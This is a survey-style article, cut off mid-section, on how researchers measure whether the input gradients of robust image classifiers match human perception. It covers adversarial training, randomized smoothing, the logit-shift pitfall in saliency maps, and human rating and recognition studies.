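# Measuring how well a classifier's gradients match human perception

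## What it means for a classifier's gradients to be perceptually aligned

Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients of an image classifier that people find meaningful. An input gradient has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the classifier's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. The input gradient of an ordinary neural network looks like static when displayed as a picture. If the network has been trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input, the picture often looks like a rough sketch of the object in the photograph. Repeatedly changing the photograph a little along such a network's gradient for "dog" also tends to produce something dog-like. Researchers noticed this in the late 2010s and for some years mostly judged it by eye. There are now several ways to measure it, based on different ideas of what the property is.

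### Classifiers, gradients and robustness

A classifier for $C$ classes maps an image $x$, a vector of $D$ pixel values, to $C$ real numbers $f_1(x),\dots,f_C(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities,

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp f_j(x)},$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Training lowers a loss over a set of labelled images. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p_y(x)$ for an image with label $y$. An input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of these quantities (a logit, a probability, the loss) with respect to the pixels. A gradient map is that vector displayed as an image; much of the literature calls it a saliency map.

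Neural networks have an odd weakness, which Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, review at length. For virtually any image that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can find a change too small to see that flips the prediction, although random noise has to be very strong to do the same. The most common remedy is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary loss with a worst case:

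$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change. The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. It typically does this by moving $\delta$ a small distance along the input gradient of the loss several times, bringing it back within the permitted size after each move. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. A classifier is called robust if such perturbations don't change its predictions.

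### The first observations and the name

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mainly studied the drawbacks of robustness, and reported the gradients' alignment with human perception as an unexpected benefit. They displayed the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people would pick out, while the standard networks' gradients had no visible pattern. The team processed the gradients only for display, and only on the photographs, where they clipped each gradient at three standard deviations from its mean and rescaled it.

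Tsipras and colleagues also started from a test image and followed the loss gradient well beyond the size of the perturbations used in training. With a robust network, the result often looked like a member of another class, whereas a standard network gave a noisy version of the original. They called these experiments "only exploratory" and credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with observing both effects earlier, on digit and character recognition, in networks trained with a penalty on their input gradients.

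In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made practical use of the second effect. They repeatedly changed an image to raise the classifier's output for a chosen class, a procedure known as targeted gradient ascent. With a single robust classifier per dataset, they could generate images, fill in missing regions and turn horses into zebras, which they took as a sign of "more human-aligned gradients". High accuracy wasn't necessary, since the classifier they used to generate ImageNet samples was only 45% accurate. However, the gradient can only add features that the network has learned. If the task is so easy that the background is enough to identify the class, the procedure may not change the animal meaningfully, as happened with one kind of robust horse-and-zebra classifier.

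The name came from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, who wanted to know whether the effect was a quirk of adversarial training. They tested it on randomized smoothing, a different route to robustness. Randomized smoothing takes a base network $f$ and averages its outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big].$$

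The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a larger $\sigma$ increases robustness but lowers accuracy. The advantage is a provable guarantee that the prediction stays constant within a certain distance of $x$, but users can't compute the average exactly and have to estimate it by sampling.

Kaur and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and smoothed it with $\sigma=0.5$. They then ran targeted gradient ascent, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting images resembled the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network, while a standard network produced grain. With larger $\sigma$, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object rather than features of the class scattered across the image. This evidence comes from looking at examples. It makes an explanation specific to adversarial training unlikely,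 but two training methods are weak evidence for a general property of robust classifiers, and Kaur and colleagues claimed only to have supported that hypothesis.

Even weakly robust classifiers can have perceptually aligned gradients. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) reported such gradients in networks trained against only very small perturbations. These networks resist attacks poorly but lose little accuracy, and the paper used them to locate objects in images with little or no location data for training. More recently, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) used the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to correct the intermediate outputs of an image generator.

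### Three phenomena under one name

By 2023 the term covered several things. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated three of them:

- The gradients of robust models highlight features that matter to people, and pick out the parts of the image that identify the class.
- Following the gradients of robust models, step after step, generates images of a chosen class.
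- Gradient maps look sharper after averaging over noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines SmoothGrad as the expected gradient at $x+\eta$ for Gaussian noise $\eta$. The order of averaging and differentiation can be swapped, so this equals the gradient of the smoothed function $\hat f_\sigma$. A SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network is therefore the plain input gradient of a randomized-smoothing classifier built from that network.

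However, a classifier's gradients can work well for highlighting but poorly for image generation, or the reverse. The gradient map for a single photograph may have large entries on the dog and small ones on the grass, while the signs of those entries are useless for drawing a dog. Targeted gradient ascent depends on the signs, and on the gradients at every intermediate image, many of which look like nothing in the training data. A convincing final picture is therefore weak evidence about the gradient map at the starting photograph.

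According to Srinivas and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for image generation, while Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use it for highlighting. This roughly matches how Ganz and colleagues introduce the idea, as gradients that are meaningful to people. But they test whether a network has the property through generation, by running targeted gradient ascent and checking by eye whether features of the target class appear. Aggarwal and colleagues use both meanings in one sentence. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone what evidence an author has, and a measure validated on one of these phenomena may not track the other.

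### Four choices in every measure

To justify judging perceptual alignment by eye, Ganz and colleagues called it "a qualitative trait" for which no quantitative metrics existed, and added that there are infinitely many equally good directions in which to change an image towards a class. The claim about metrics is wrong, or at least too strong. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues had proposed a score for the alignment between the gradient and the image itself in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), which Ganz and colleagues cite in the same passage, and further numerical scores followed in 2020. The weaker claim that nobody had shown any of these scores to track human perception holds up better. Etmann and colleagues warned against fully equating their score with interpretability, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2020) treated the human-likeness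 of robust networks as a hypothesis still awaiting confirmation.

Measuring perceptual alignment requires choosing which gradient to take, what to compare it with, how to compute the similarity, and how to combine the results over images.

Researchers are surprisingly casual about which quantity they differentiate. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss. Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of a logit, averaged over noise. Etmann and colleagues differentiated the logit of the predicted class and, in a second version of their score, the difference between two logits. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) defines a saliency map as the gradient of the loss, but cites for this definition Etmann and colleagues, who differentiate a class output instead. The same looseness appears in other research. *A Backdoor-based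 Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods for explaining predictions generally fail to distinguish logits from probabilities, and that the results of gradient-based methods vary considerably with the choice.

Most of the theoretical assumptions in a measure of perceptual alignment lie in the choice of what to compare the gradient with. This can be the input image, a reference direction pointing towards other images of the class, a generative model's estimate of how to make the image more probable, or a map of the regions that people consider important. If infinitely many directions are equally meaningful, as suggested earlier, a low similarity to one of them doesn't show that a gradient is meaningless.

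The similarity function determines which differences count. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores the gradient's size. Etmann and colleagues also take the absolute value, so a gradient pointing directly away from the image scores the same as one pointing along it. Srinivas and colleagues instead compare gradients as pictures, which requires a rule for turning signed derivatives into pixel values. They use LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features and fitted to human judgments.

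Finally, Etmann and colleagues reported medians over images because outliers distorted the mean. Across their ImageNet networks, the median alignment rose with the median robustness, but they stressed that the relation holds on average and that non-linear networks don't always follow it. The relation across images within a single network can be much less regular than the trend across networks.

### Adding the same function to every logit

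The choice of gradient can undermine a measure completely. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with a very short argument. Take any differentiable function $g$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x)$. The new probabilities are

$$\tilde p_i(x)=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=p_i(x).$$

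The two classifiers assign the same probabilities to every possible image, so their accuracy and robustness are identical. But each logit gradient has changed from $\nabla f_i(x)$ to $\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$, where $g$ is arbitrary.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with a cat logit of $3x_1$ and a dog logit of $x_1$. The gradient of the cat logit is $(3,0)$, which correctly shows that only the first pixel matters. If we add $50x_2$ to both logits, the gradient becomes $(3,50)$ and the map highlights the second pixel, which still has no influence on any prediction.

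The same trick can inflate an alignment score. If $g(x)=\tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$, its gradient is $cx$, a multiple of the image. As $c$ grows, every logit gradient approaches the direction of the image, and the single-logit score of Etmann and colleagues approaches its maximum on every photograph. A standard classifier could therefore score as nearly perfectly aligned while remaining exactly as easy to fool as before.

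Gradients in which the shared term cancels are immune. For the log probability,

$$\nabla \log p_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)-\sum_j p_j(x)\,\nabla f_j(x).$$

Adding $g$ adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, subtracts exactly $\nabla g$ in the second, so the two cancel. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log probability, and of the probability itself are therefore also unchanged. The added function also cancels in a difference between two logits, $f_i-f_j$. In the toy case, the difference has gradient $(2,0)$ before and after. Etmann and colleagues recognized this in 2019. Their second score uses the logit difference between the predicted class and its nearest rival because single logits need not carry information about the decision, while their differences do. Averaging a single logit's gradient over noise doesn't solve the problem,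 because it only replaces $\nabla g$ with a smoothed $\nabla g$.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds such a function deliberately. It alters a pretrained ImageNet network without changing its probabilities, and heatmaps based on the logits then highlight the upper left corner whatever class the network assigns. Heatmaps based on probabilities do not change. (These heatmaps come from the last convolutional layer, not from the pixels, but the algebra is the same.) Differences could also arise by accident. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs near a given image but very different logit gradients, because the cross-entropy loss does not depend on the shared term and so does not directly constrain it.

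The gradients that are immune to the logit shift have other problems. When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, and small irregularities left over from training can dominate what remains. The gradient of a logit difference doesn't shrink in this way, but with more than two classes someone has to choose which other class to compare against. Srinivas and Fleuret also describe a second manipulation, which does affect loss gradients. It adds to the loss a sine wave of tiny amplitude $a$ and high frequency $m$. This changes the loss by at most $a$, but it can change the derivative at each pixel by as much as $am$, which has no upper limit as $m$ grows. For robust classifiers this is less of a concern than the logit shift, because the sine wave slightly alters the loss and because averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$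 multiplies the wave by $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is close to zero at the high frequencies that cause the trouble.

The logit gradient often gives better pictures even though it is the vulnerable one. Kaur and colleagues found that raising the averaged logit produced more convincing images than lowering the cross-entropy, and in the 2024 benchmark gradient-based methods located the relevant regions better when used to explain logits. Srinivas and Fleuret offer a possible reason. One can read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density over images of class $i$. Under this reading, if classes are equally common, the logit gradient points in the direction that makes the image more typical of the class, and adding $g$ changes the network's implicit model of images in general without changing how it tells classes apart. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a measure built on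 single logits partly rates the classifier's implicit model of images, and two networks that make identical predictions can receive very different ratings.

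## Asking people to judge gradient maps and altered images

Perceptual alignment is defined by human perception, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people. They can rate a gradient map, or say what an image shows after targeted gradient ascent. The first task tests highlighting and the second tests generation, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

### A rating study with 65 students

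Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps. They used ten test images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ten from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. Each image was shown with maps from three networks: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra smoothing step. This step blurs the network's internal feature maps after the first block of layers and adds the blurred version back to the original. Each student rated all 60 image-map pairs in random order, without knowing which network had produced each map. All the maps showed the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so they could in principle contain structure that has no effect on any prediction.

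The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The sufficiency statement was "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision," and the trust statement was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." In a final block, they saw the three maps for the same image side by side and picked the most comprehensible one. The table shows the results alongside automatic metrics for the same networks. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Fashion-MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10.

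| | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (mean rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Picked as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 2.33 | 13.12 / 2.55 | 11.77 / 2.54 |
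| Faithfulness (ROAD, higher is better) | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| Accuracy on unaltered test images | 89.9% / 90.9% | 79.9% / 80.5% | 80.3% / 80.8% |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about one point. Smoothing added another 0.34 for sufficiency but only 0.06 for trust. Even the smoothed maps scored barely above the neutral midpoint of 3. In their comments, the students often called the standard maps "too noisy" and those from adversarially trained models "sharper but incomplete".

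Some of the published statistics don't fit the study's design. With 65 people and 20 images, there should be 1,300 ratings per network. The published means and standard deviations would then imply an F statistic (the variation between networks relative to the variation within them) of about 650 for sufficiency. The paper reports about 200, which would fit roughly 400 ratings per network. It also reports a p-value of about $3\times10^{-11}$ for the 0.06 difference in trust. If most differences were a single point, students would have to have given both maps the same trust rating in almost nine out of ten cases to produce that p-value. The gap between standard and adversarially trained maps is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but I would put little weight on the claim that smoothing increases trust.

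The small number of images limits the findings more than the number of raters does. Let $d_{ri}$ be the difference between the ratings that rater $r$ gives to two maps of image $i$. The variance of the average difference over $R$ raters and $I$ images is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{images}}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{RI}.$$

Adding raters doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a small sample of images. If the true difference varies between images with a standard deviation of half a point, 20 images leave a standard error of at least 0.11, however many people take part. The one-point effect of adversarial training is much larger than that, but the 0.06 effect of smoothing on trust is smaller. There was also only one network per training method and dataset, so the ratings can't separate the effect of a training method from random variation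 between training runs.

Raters who work in computer vision have seen many gradient maps and have views on what a good one looks like. Some will know that adversarial training produces cleaner maps, and could guess the type of network even with the label hidden. Ratings from people in the field may therefore partly reflect its existing preferences, and people without this background might respond differently.

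### What the ratings track

Bhusal and colleagues computed their automatic metrics on 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly, not specifically on the 20 images in the survey. Readers can therefore compare the metrics with the ratings for each network, but can't tell whether students preferred the individual maps that did better on a metric.

The Gini index measures how far a map concentrates on a few pixels. With the absolute values of the gradient sorted from smallest to largest, $|v|_{(1)}\le\dots\le|v|_{(D)}$, it is

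$$G(v)=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{|v|_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{D-k+0.5}{D}.$$

The sparsity index is 0 if all the entries are equal in size and almost 1 if only one is nonzero. Adversarial training raised the index on both datasets, in line with the ratings. Smoothing lowered it very slightly, although students preferred the smoothed maps by about two to one, so sparsity alone doesn't explain their preferences.

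To test stability, Bhusal and colleagues added noise that left the prediction unchanged and compared the maps before and after, using a standard index of structural similarity. The standard networks did worst, the adversarially trained ones better and the smoothed ones best, which is the same order as the ratings. On relative output stability, however, the standard networks did best, even though the students liked their maps least. This metric divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest value over nearby images with the same predicted class. The formula may partly explain the result. Adversarial training reduces how much the logits change, which shrinks the denominator, and the relative change becomes very large wherever a map has entries close to zero, as sparse maps do.

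The comparison with ROAD is the most informative. ROAD removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, replaces them with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings, and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. This is meant to show whether the map picks out pixels that the classifier uses. On Fashion-MNIST the standard and adversarially trained networks scored almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.21, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was small. Some networks may be less affected by missing pixels than others, which makes ROAD scores harder to compare between networks. Still, these results give little sign that the much higher sufficiency ratings came from much more faithful maps.

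Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because the students couldn't know how accurate each network was. They rated their trust in the adversarially trained networks a full point higher than in the standard ones, although the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Those networks were far more accurate under attack, so the extra trust wasn't necessarily misplaced. To test whether a map supports justified trust, researchers would have to check whether people trust the classifier more when it is right than when it is wrong.

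### How display choices change a map

An input gradient for a colour photograph has three signed numbers per pixel, which researchers must convert into an image before people can rate it. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) applied a common conversion method to gradients from skin lesion classifiers. They took absolute values, summed the three colour channels, capped the result at the 99th percentile and rescaled it to between 0 and 1.

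Taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect. A gradient $v$ and its opposite $-v$ produce the same map, although following them changes the image in opposite ways. Colour channels can also cancel if their derivatives are added before taking the absolute value. If a pixel has derivatives of $+3$ for red, $-3$ for green and 0 for blue, the sum of absolute values is 6 and the pixel looks important. Adding the signed values first gives 0, and the pixel appears dark.

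The cap has a large effect on contrast. Suppose a map has a median value of 0.1, a 99th percentile of 1 and a maximum of 20. Without the cap, the median pixel gets a brightness of 0.005, or about 1 on a 255-level screen, so the map looks like a few bright dots on black. With the cap, the same pixel gets a brightness of 0.1, or about 25, and faint structure becomes visible, whether it is the outline of a lesion or background noise. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cap sets only about 500 of the roughly 50,000 pixels to full brightness.

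Rescaling each map separately also hides the size of the gradient, so a network that hardly reacts to any pixel can get a map as bright as that of a network that reacts strongly to many. Because ratings depend on the display settings as well as the gradient, rating studies should use the same settings for every network and check that the networks rank in the same order under different settings. Rescaling doesn't change the Gini index but the cap does, so the sparsity of the raw gradient may differ from that of the picture raters saw.

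Margeloiu and colleagues had no outside raters. They marked in green the maps they considered most coherent, meaning those that mostly highlight the lesion and not the skin around it. Maps from networks trained against perturbations of size 4 and 7 looked best to them, while noise returned at size 9. They also showed failures in which the maps of robust networks highlighted hairs or dark regions, or were just noisy. Because their definition of coherence is about location, researchers can check it against marked lesion regions without asking for opinions.

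### Convincing maps that barely depend on the network

A map can look good for reasons unrelated to the classifier. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the new maps with the originals (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). For a linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights has to change the map. If a method's maps stay much the same after the weights become random, people can't use them to find out what the network has learned. In a second test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

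*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of the network's weights and its training data. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and its maps tend to look crisp. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the usual comparison with an edge detector, which can produce a coherent outline of a dog without a classifier.

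The plain input gradient does much better on this test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to randomizing the weights. The result of Adebayo and colleagues is therefore a reason to distrust visual appeal as evidence, but not to dismiss input gradients. Tsipras and colleagues were impressed that the gradients of robust networks follow edges, but an edge detector's output does too. A rating study could address this by adding an edge map of each photograph as a condition. If raters found edge maps as sufficient as the maps of robust networks, high ratings would be weak evidence about the classifier.

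A map can pass the randomization test and still highlight the wrong pixels, because depending on the network's weights doesn't make a map accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* found that its maps changed a lot after randomization, but this doesn't support its conclusion that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. The 2021 investigation suggests that randomization may also make the network's function less smooth, which would add noise to the gradient regardless of what the network had learned.

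*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images used. It combines two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, so the paper concludes that sanity checks give no reason to prefer either method. The same design could be useful in human studies, where raters would guess from the map which object the network was trained to recognise, with a chance level of 50%.

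A similar worry applies to *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), which splits each map into a part in the tangent space (the directions that keep an image looking natural) and a part at right angles to it. In the examples shown, the tangent part looks structured and the remainder doesn't. However, the tangent space consists of image-like directions, so even random noise would probably look somewhat structured after projection onto it. The visual contrast alone can't show that the structure came from the classifier.

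### Altered images judged by eye

Most claims about image generation, including those of Ganz and colleagues, rest on an informal version of the second design. Kaur and colleagues changed ImageNet photographs by up to 40 units of Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and looked at the results themselves. They chose the starting images and target classes at random, which guards against picking only the best examples.

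A change of 40 is large, almost a third of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130). More importantly, the people looking at the result knew the target class, and someone who expects a crab will find claws in an ambiguous texture more easily than someone who doesn't. The test also has no pass mark, so it can separate a standard network from a robust one but is little use for ranking two robust networks.

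Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) showed altered images to 11 people in a pilot study for *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. The study covered three kinds of network: a standard one, one trained with a penalty on its input gradients, and one trained by distillation, in which a network learns from an earlier network's output probabilities. The images were digits that an attack had altered until the network classified each one as a chosen different digit. Each participant saw 30 of them without the original labels and typed the two most plausible answers a reasonable classifier might give, or "N/A" if no digit seemed plausible.

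On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, participants named the target digit as most plausible for 16.4% of images from the gradient-penalized network, 2.0% from the standard network and none from the distilled one. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. The standard network came surprisingly close to the penalized one on house numbers, which doesn't fit the idea that only robust networks produce meaningful changes. The MNIST attack altered a few selected pixels at a time, which isn't ordinary gradient ascent, while the attack on house numbers repeatedly followed the sign of the gradient.

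Ross and Doshi-Velez also counted how often the network's mistake was "reasonable", meaning that the participant either found the target plausible or marked the image as unrecognizable. The penalized network's mistakes were reasonable 41.8% of the time on MNIST and 81.5% on house numbers, compared with 26.0% and 63.3% for the standard network, with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. But this measure counts an image that the attack made unrecognizable in the network's favour, so the share of participants who named the target is the better measure. Only Ross and Doshi-Velez inspected the gradient maps, and they said that they could make no quantitative claims.

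### Controlled recognition experiments

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a much more careful experiment. They took photographs from nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and altered each one towards each of the other eight. To make the changes, they used four networks with the same architecture, one standard and three adversarially trained against perturbations of size 1, 3 and 10. They followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for hundreds or thousands of steps, while keeping the total change within a fixed budget. Because cross-entropy stays the same when the same function is added to every logit, such an addition would not have affected their images.

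Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online and screened them with a practice task. In each trial, an image appeared for 200 milliseconds and the participant then chose one of nine labelled buttons, whose positions changed every time. The participants didn't know the target class. Each session mixed 100 main trials with others that showed either unaltered photographs or simple pictures of blue circles and triangles, which anyone paying attention should get right.

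The simple pictures gave an estimate of how often each person pressed a button at random. If a person does this on a fraction $\lambda$ of trials, and would otherwise choose the target with probability $p$, the observed rate is

$$q=(1-\lambda)\,p+\frac{\lambda}{9},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\lambda/9}{1-\lambda}.$$

For example, someone who presses randomly on 10% of trials and chooses the target on 55% of all trials has a corrected rate of about 60%. Gaziv and colleagues applied this type of correction to each participant.

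At a budget of 30, people chose the target class about 60% of the time when shown images from the network trained at size 3, and the network trained at size 10 also worked reliably. Changes from the standard network had no targeted effect. A separate experiment aimed only to move people away from the original category, and at the same budget about 90% of answers no longer matched it. This is weaker evidence of alignment than the 60% result, because destroying the object would also stop people from choosing the original category, whereas to choose the target they had to recognize the particular class that the gradient was meant to add.

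How often people choose the target class for an unaltered photograph is a better baseline than the 11% expected from random button presses. Random guessing is the right baseline only for an image that gives no information, and people rarely call a clear photograph of a dog a crab. Gaziv and colleagues included the unaltered baseline. They also mixed the starting photograph with a real photograph of the target class, limited the change to the same budget, and found no effect on people's answers. So following a robust network's gradient changes people's answers considerably more than moving the same distance towards an actual example of the class.

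The effect also appeared with photographs from other sources (51% and 55%) and was highest, at 70%, when the starting image was random noise. But Gaziv and colleagues noted that the images made from noise often looked unconvincing for some targets. In a forced choice among nine options, the image only has to look more like the target than like the other eight, and a weak resemblance is enough when the starting image is noise. Recognition rates therefore measure whether the gradient adds identifying features, and they can be high even when the picture is ugly or unrealistic. Realism has to be measured separately, for example with automatic ratings of image quality.

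More robust networks weren't always better aligned with human perception. At a given budget, the network trained at size 3 disrupted people's answers more than those trained at size 1 or size 10. Even the best network didn't match people exactly. The change had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as much as those of a second network of the same type. These results all come from one architecture.

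### How much raters agree

An average of 60% could mean that everyone recognised the target in 60% of the images and nobody did in the rest, or that 60% of people recognised it in each image. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from at least two people per image, which is enough for an average over many images but not for telling these cases apart. They listed as an open question which of the effects are common to all people and which are specific to individuals.

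The standard way to report agreement corrects for coincidence. If two raters give the same answer on a fraction $P_o$ of images, and would do so on a fraction $P_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

With nine equally common answers, $P_e$ is 0.11, so agreement on 60% of images gives $\kappa\approx0.55$. With two equally common answers, the same agreement gives $\kappa=0.2$. Bhusal and colleagues didn't report agreement between students. Based on the shares in their final block, two students picked at random would have chosen the same kind of map about 43% of the time, compared with 33% if all three kinds had been equally popular. Students clearly leaned towards the smoothed maps but often disagreed with one another.

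Raters can disagree about gradient maps because their tastes differ, without anyone being wrong, but disagreement about what an altered image shows suggests that the image is ambiguous. Ambiguity is especially likely partway through gradient ascent, when the image crosses the classifier's boundary between two classes. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images at such boundaries, on the hypothesis that different people will see different things in them. Studies that alter images by a moderate amount therefore need several raters per image, and probably more than studies in which the change is tiny or very large.

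### Graded controls and a reference level

Even a recognition rate well above chance doesn't show how much of the target class an image contains. Yang and Zhou (2026) developed controls for this problem in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, though their judges were image classifiers and they make no claims about human perception. They studied contrastive encoders, networks that turn images and texts into vectors so that a picture's vector is close to that of its description. Their attack follows the gradient to move an image's vector closer to the text vector for a target class and further from the one for its true class.

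Yang and Zhou distinguish five levels of evidence: the intended target, similarity to that target as measured by the attacked network, recognition by an independent model, effects on tasks such as captioning, and a preregistered human study. Success at one level doesn't imply success at the next, and their experiments cover only the second and third.

Their main judge was a standard ImageNet classifier with logits $z_c$. For a class $a$, they computed the margin

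$$m_a(x)=z_a(x)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\ne a}e^{z_c(x)}\Big),$$

in which a function added to every logit cancels out. An attack could raise this margin simply by destroying the original object, since the margins of most other classes would rise as well. Yang and Zhou therefore took 16 random classes $a'$ for each image and subtracted their average change:

$$S_a=\big[m_a(x')-m_a(x)\big]-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{a'}\big[m_{a'}(x')-m_{a'}(x)\big].$$

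Here $x'$ is the altered image. If the target's margin rises by 4 and the random classes' margins rise by 3 on average, only the difference of 1 counts as evidence for the target.

To give this number a scale, they blended each starting image with a real photograph of the target class, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The evidence rose with each step, as expected. Before running the main experiment, they chose the value for the 50% blend, 5.37, as a reference level. A repeat on different images gave 4.65, so the reference level is uncertain by about 15%.

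With changes of up to a quarter of the full range in each pixel value, the best robust encoder reached 5.24 and the standard encoder, CLIP, reached 0.79. The target was among the judge's top five classes for 29% of the robust encoder's images and 1% of CLIP's. No encoder reached the original reference level. A few results lie between the two estimates of that level, and Yang and Zhou treat them as inconclusive. The attacked network's own confidence cannot replace an independent judge. CLIP's own similarity to the target was higher than the robust encoder's (0.49 against 0.32), even though the judge found far less evidence of the target in CLIP's images. Within each robust encoder, images with a larger gain in similarity also tended to show the judge more evidence of the target, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. Within CLIP, the correlation was about zero.

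A classifier also can't fully replace human judges, because changes that people can't see often fool several networks at once. But the same controls would work with people. The photograph mixtures of Gaziv and colleagues already come close to the weakest blend, since each contained only about 23% of the target image (a budget of 30 divided by a typical distance of 130 between photographs). Showing people stronger blends as well would reveal how much of a real crab photograph a blend needs before 60% of them answer "crab". This would put the effect of the gradient on a scale that doesn't depend solely on the choice of nine categories.

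## Scoring the images that gradient ascent produces

Experiments with people are slow, and every new classifier needs new participants, so many researchers use the same automatic metrics as developers of image generators. They produce thousands of images from a classifier's gradients and compute one number for the whole set. The images should resemble real photographs of a class if the gradient adds realistic features of that class, but not if it mostly adds grain. This tests whether gradients can generate realistic features, but not whether they highlight the relevant parts of an existing image. The number also depends on several things other than the gradient, some of which can affect it more than the classifier does.

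### From a seed to a set of images

Targeted gradient ascent gives the same result every time from the same starting image, so a varied set of images needs varied starting images, or seeds. Santurkar and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the training images in each class $y$, and drew seeds from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance. From each seed $x_0$ they followed the gradient to lower the cross-entropy loss for the class, staying within a distance $\epsilon$ of the seed:

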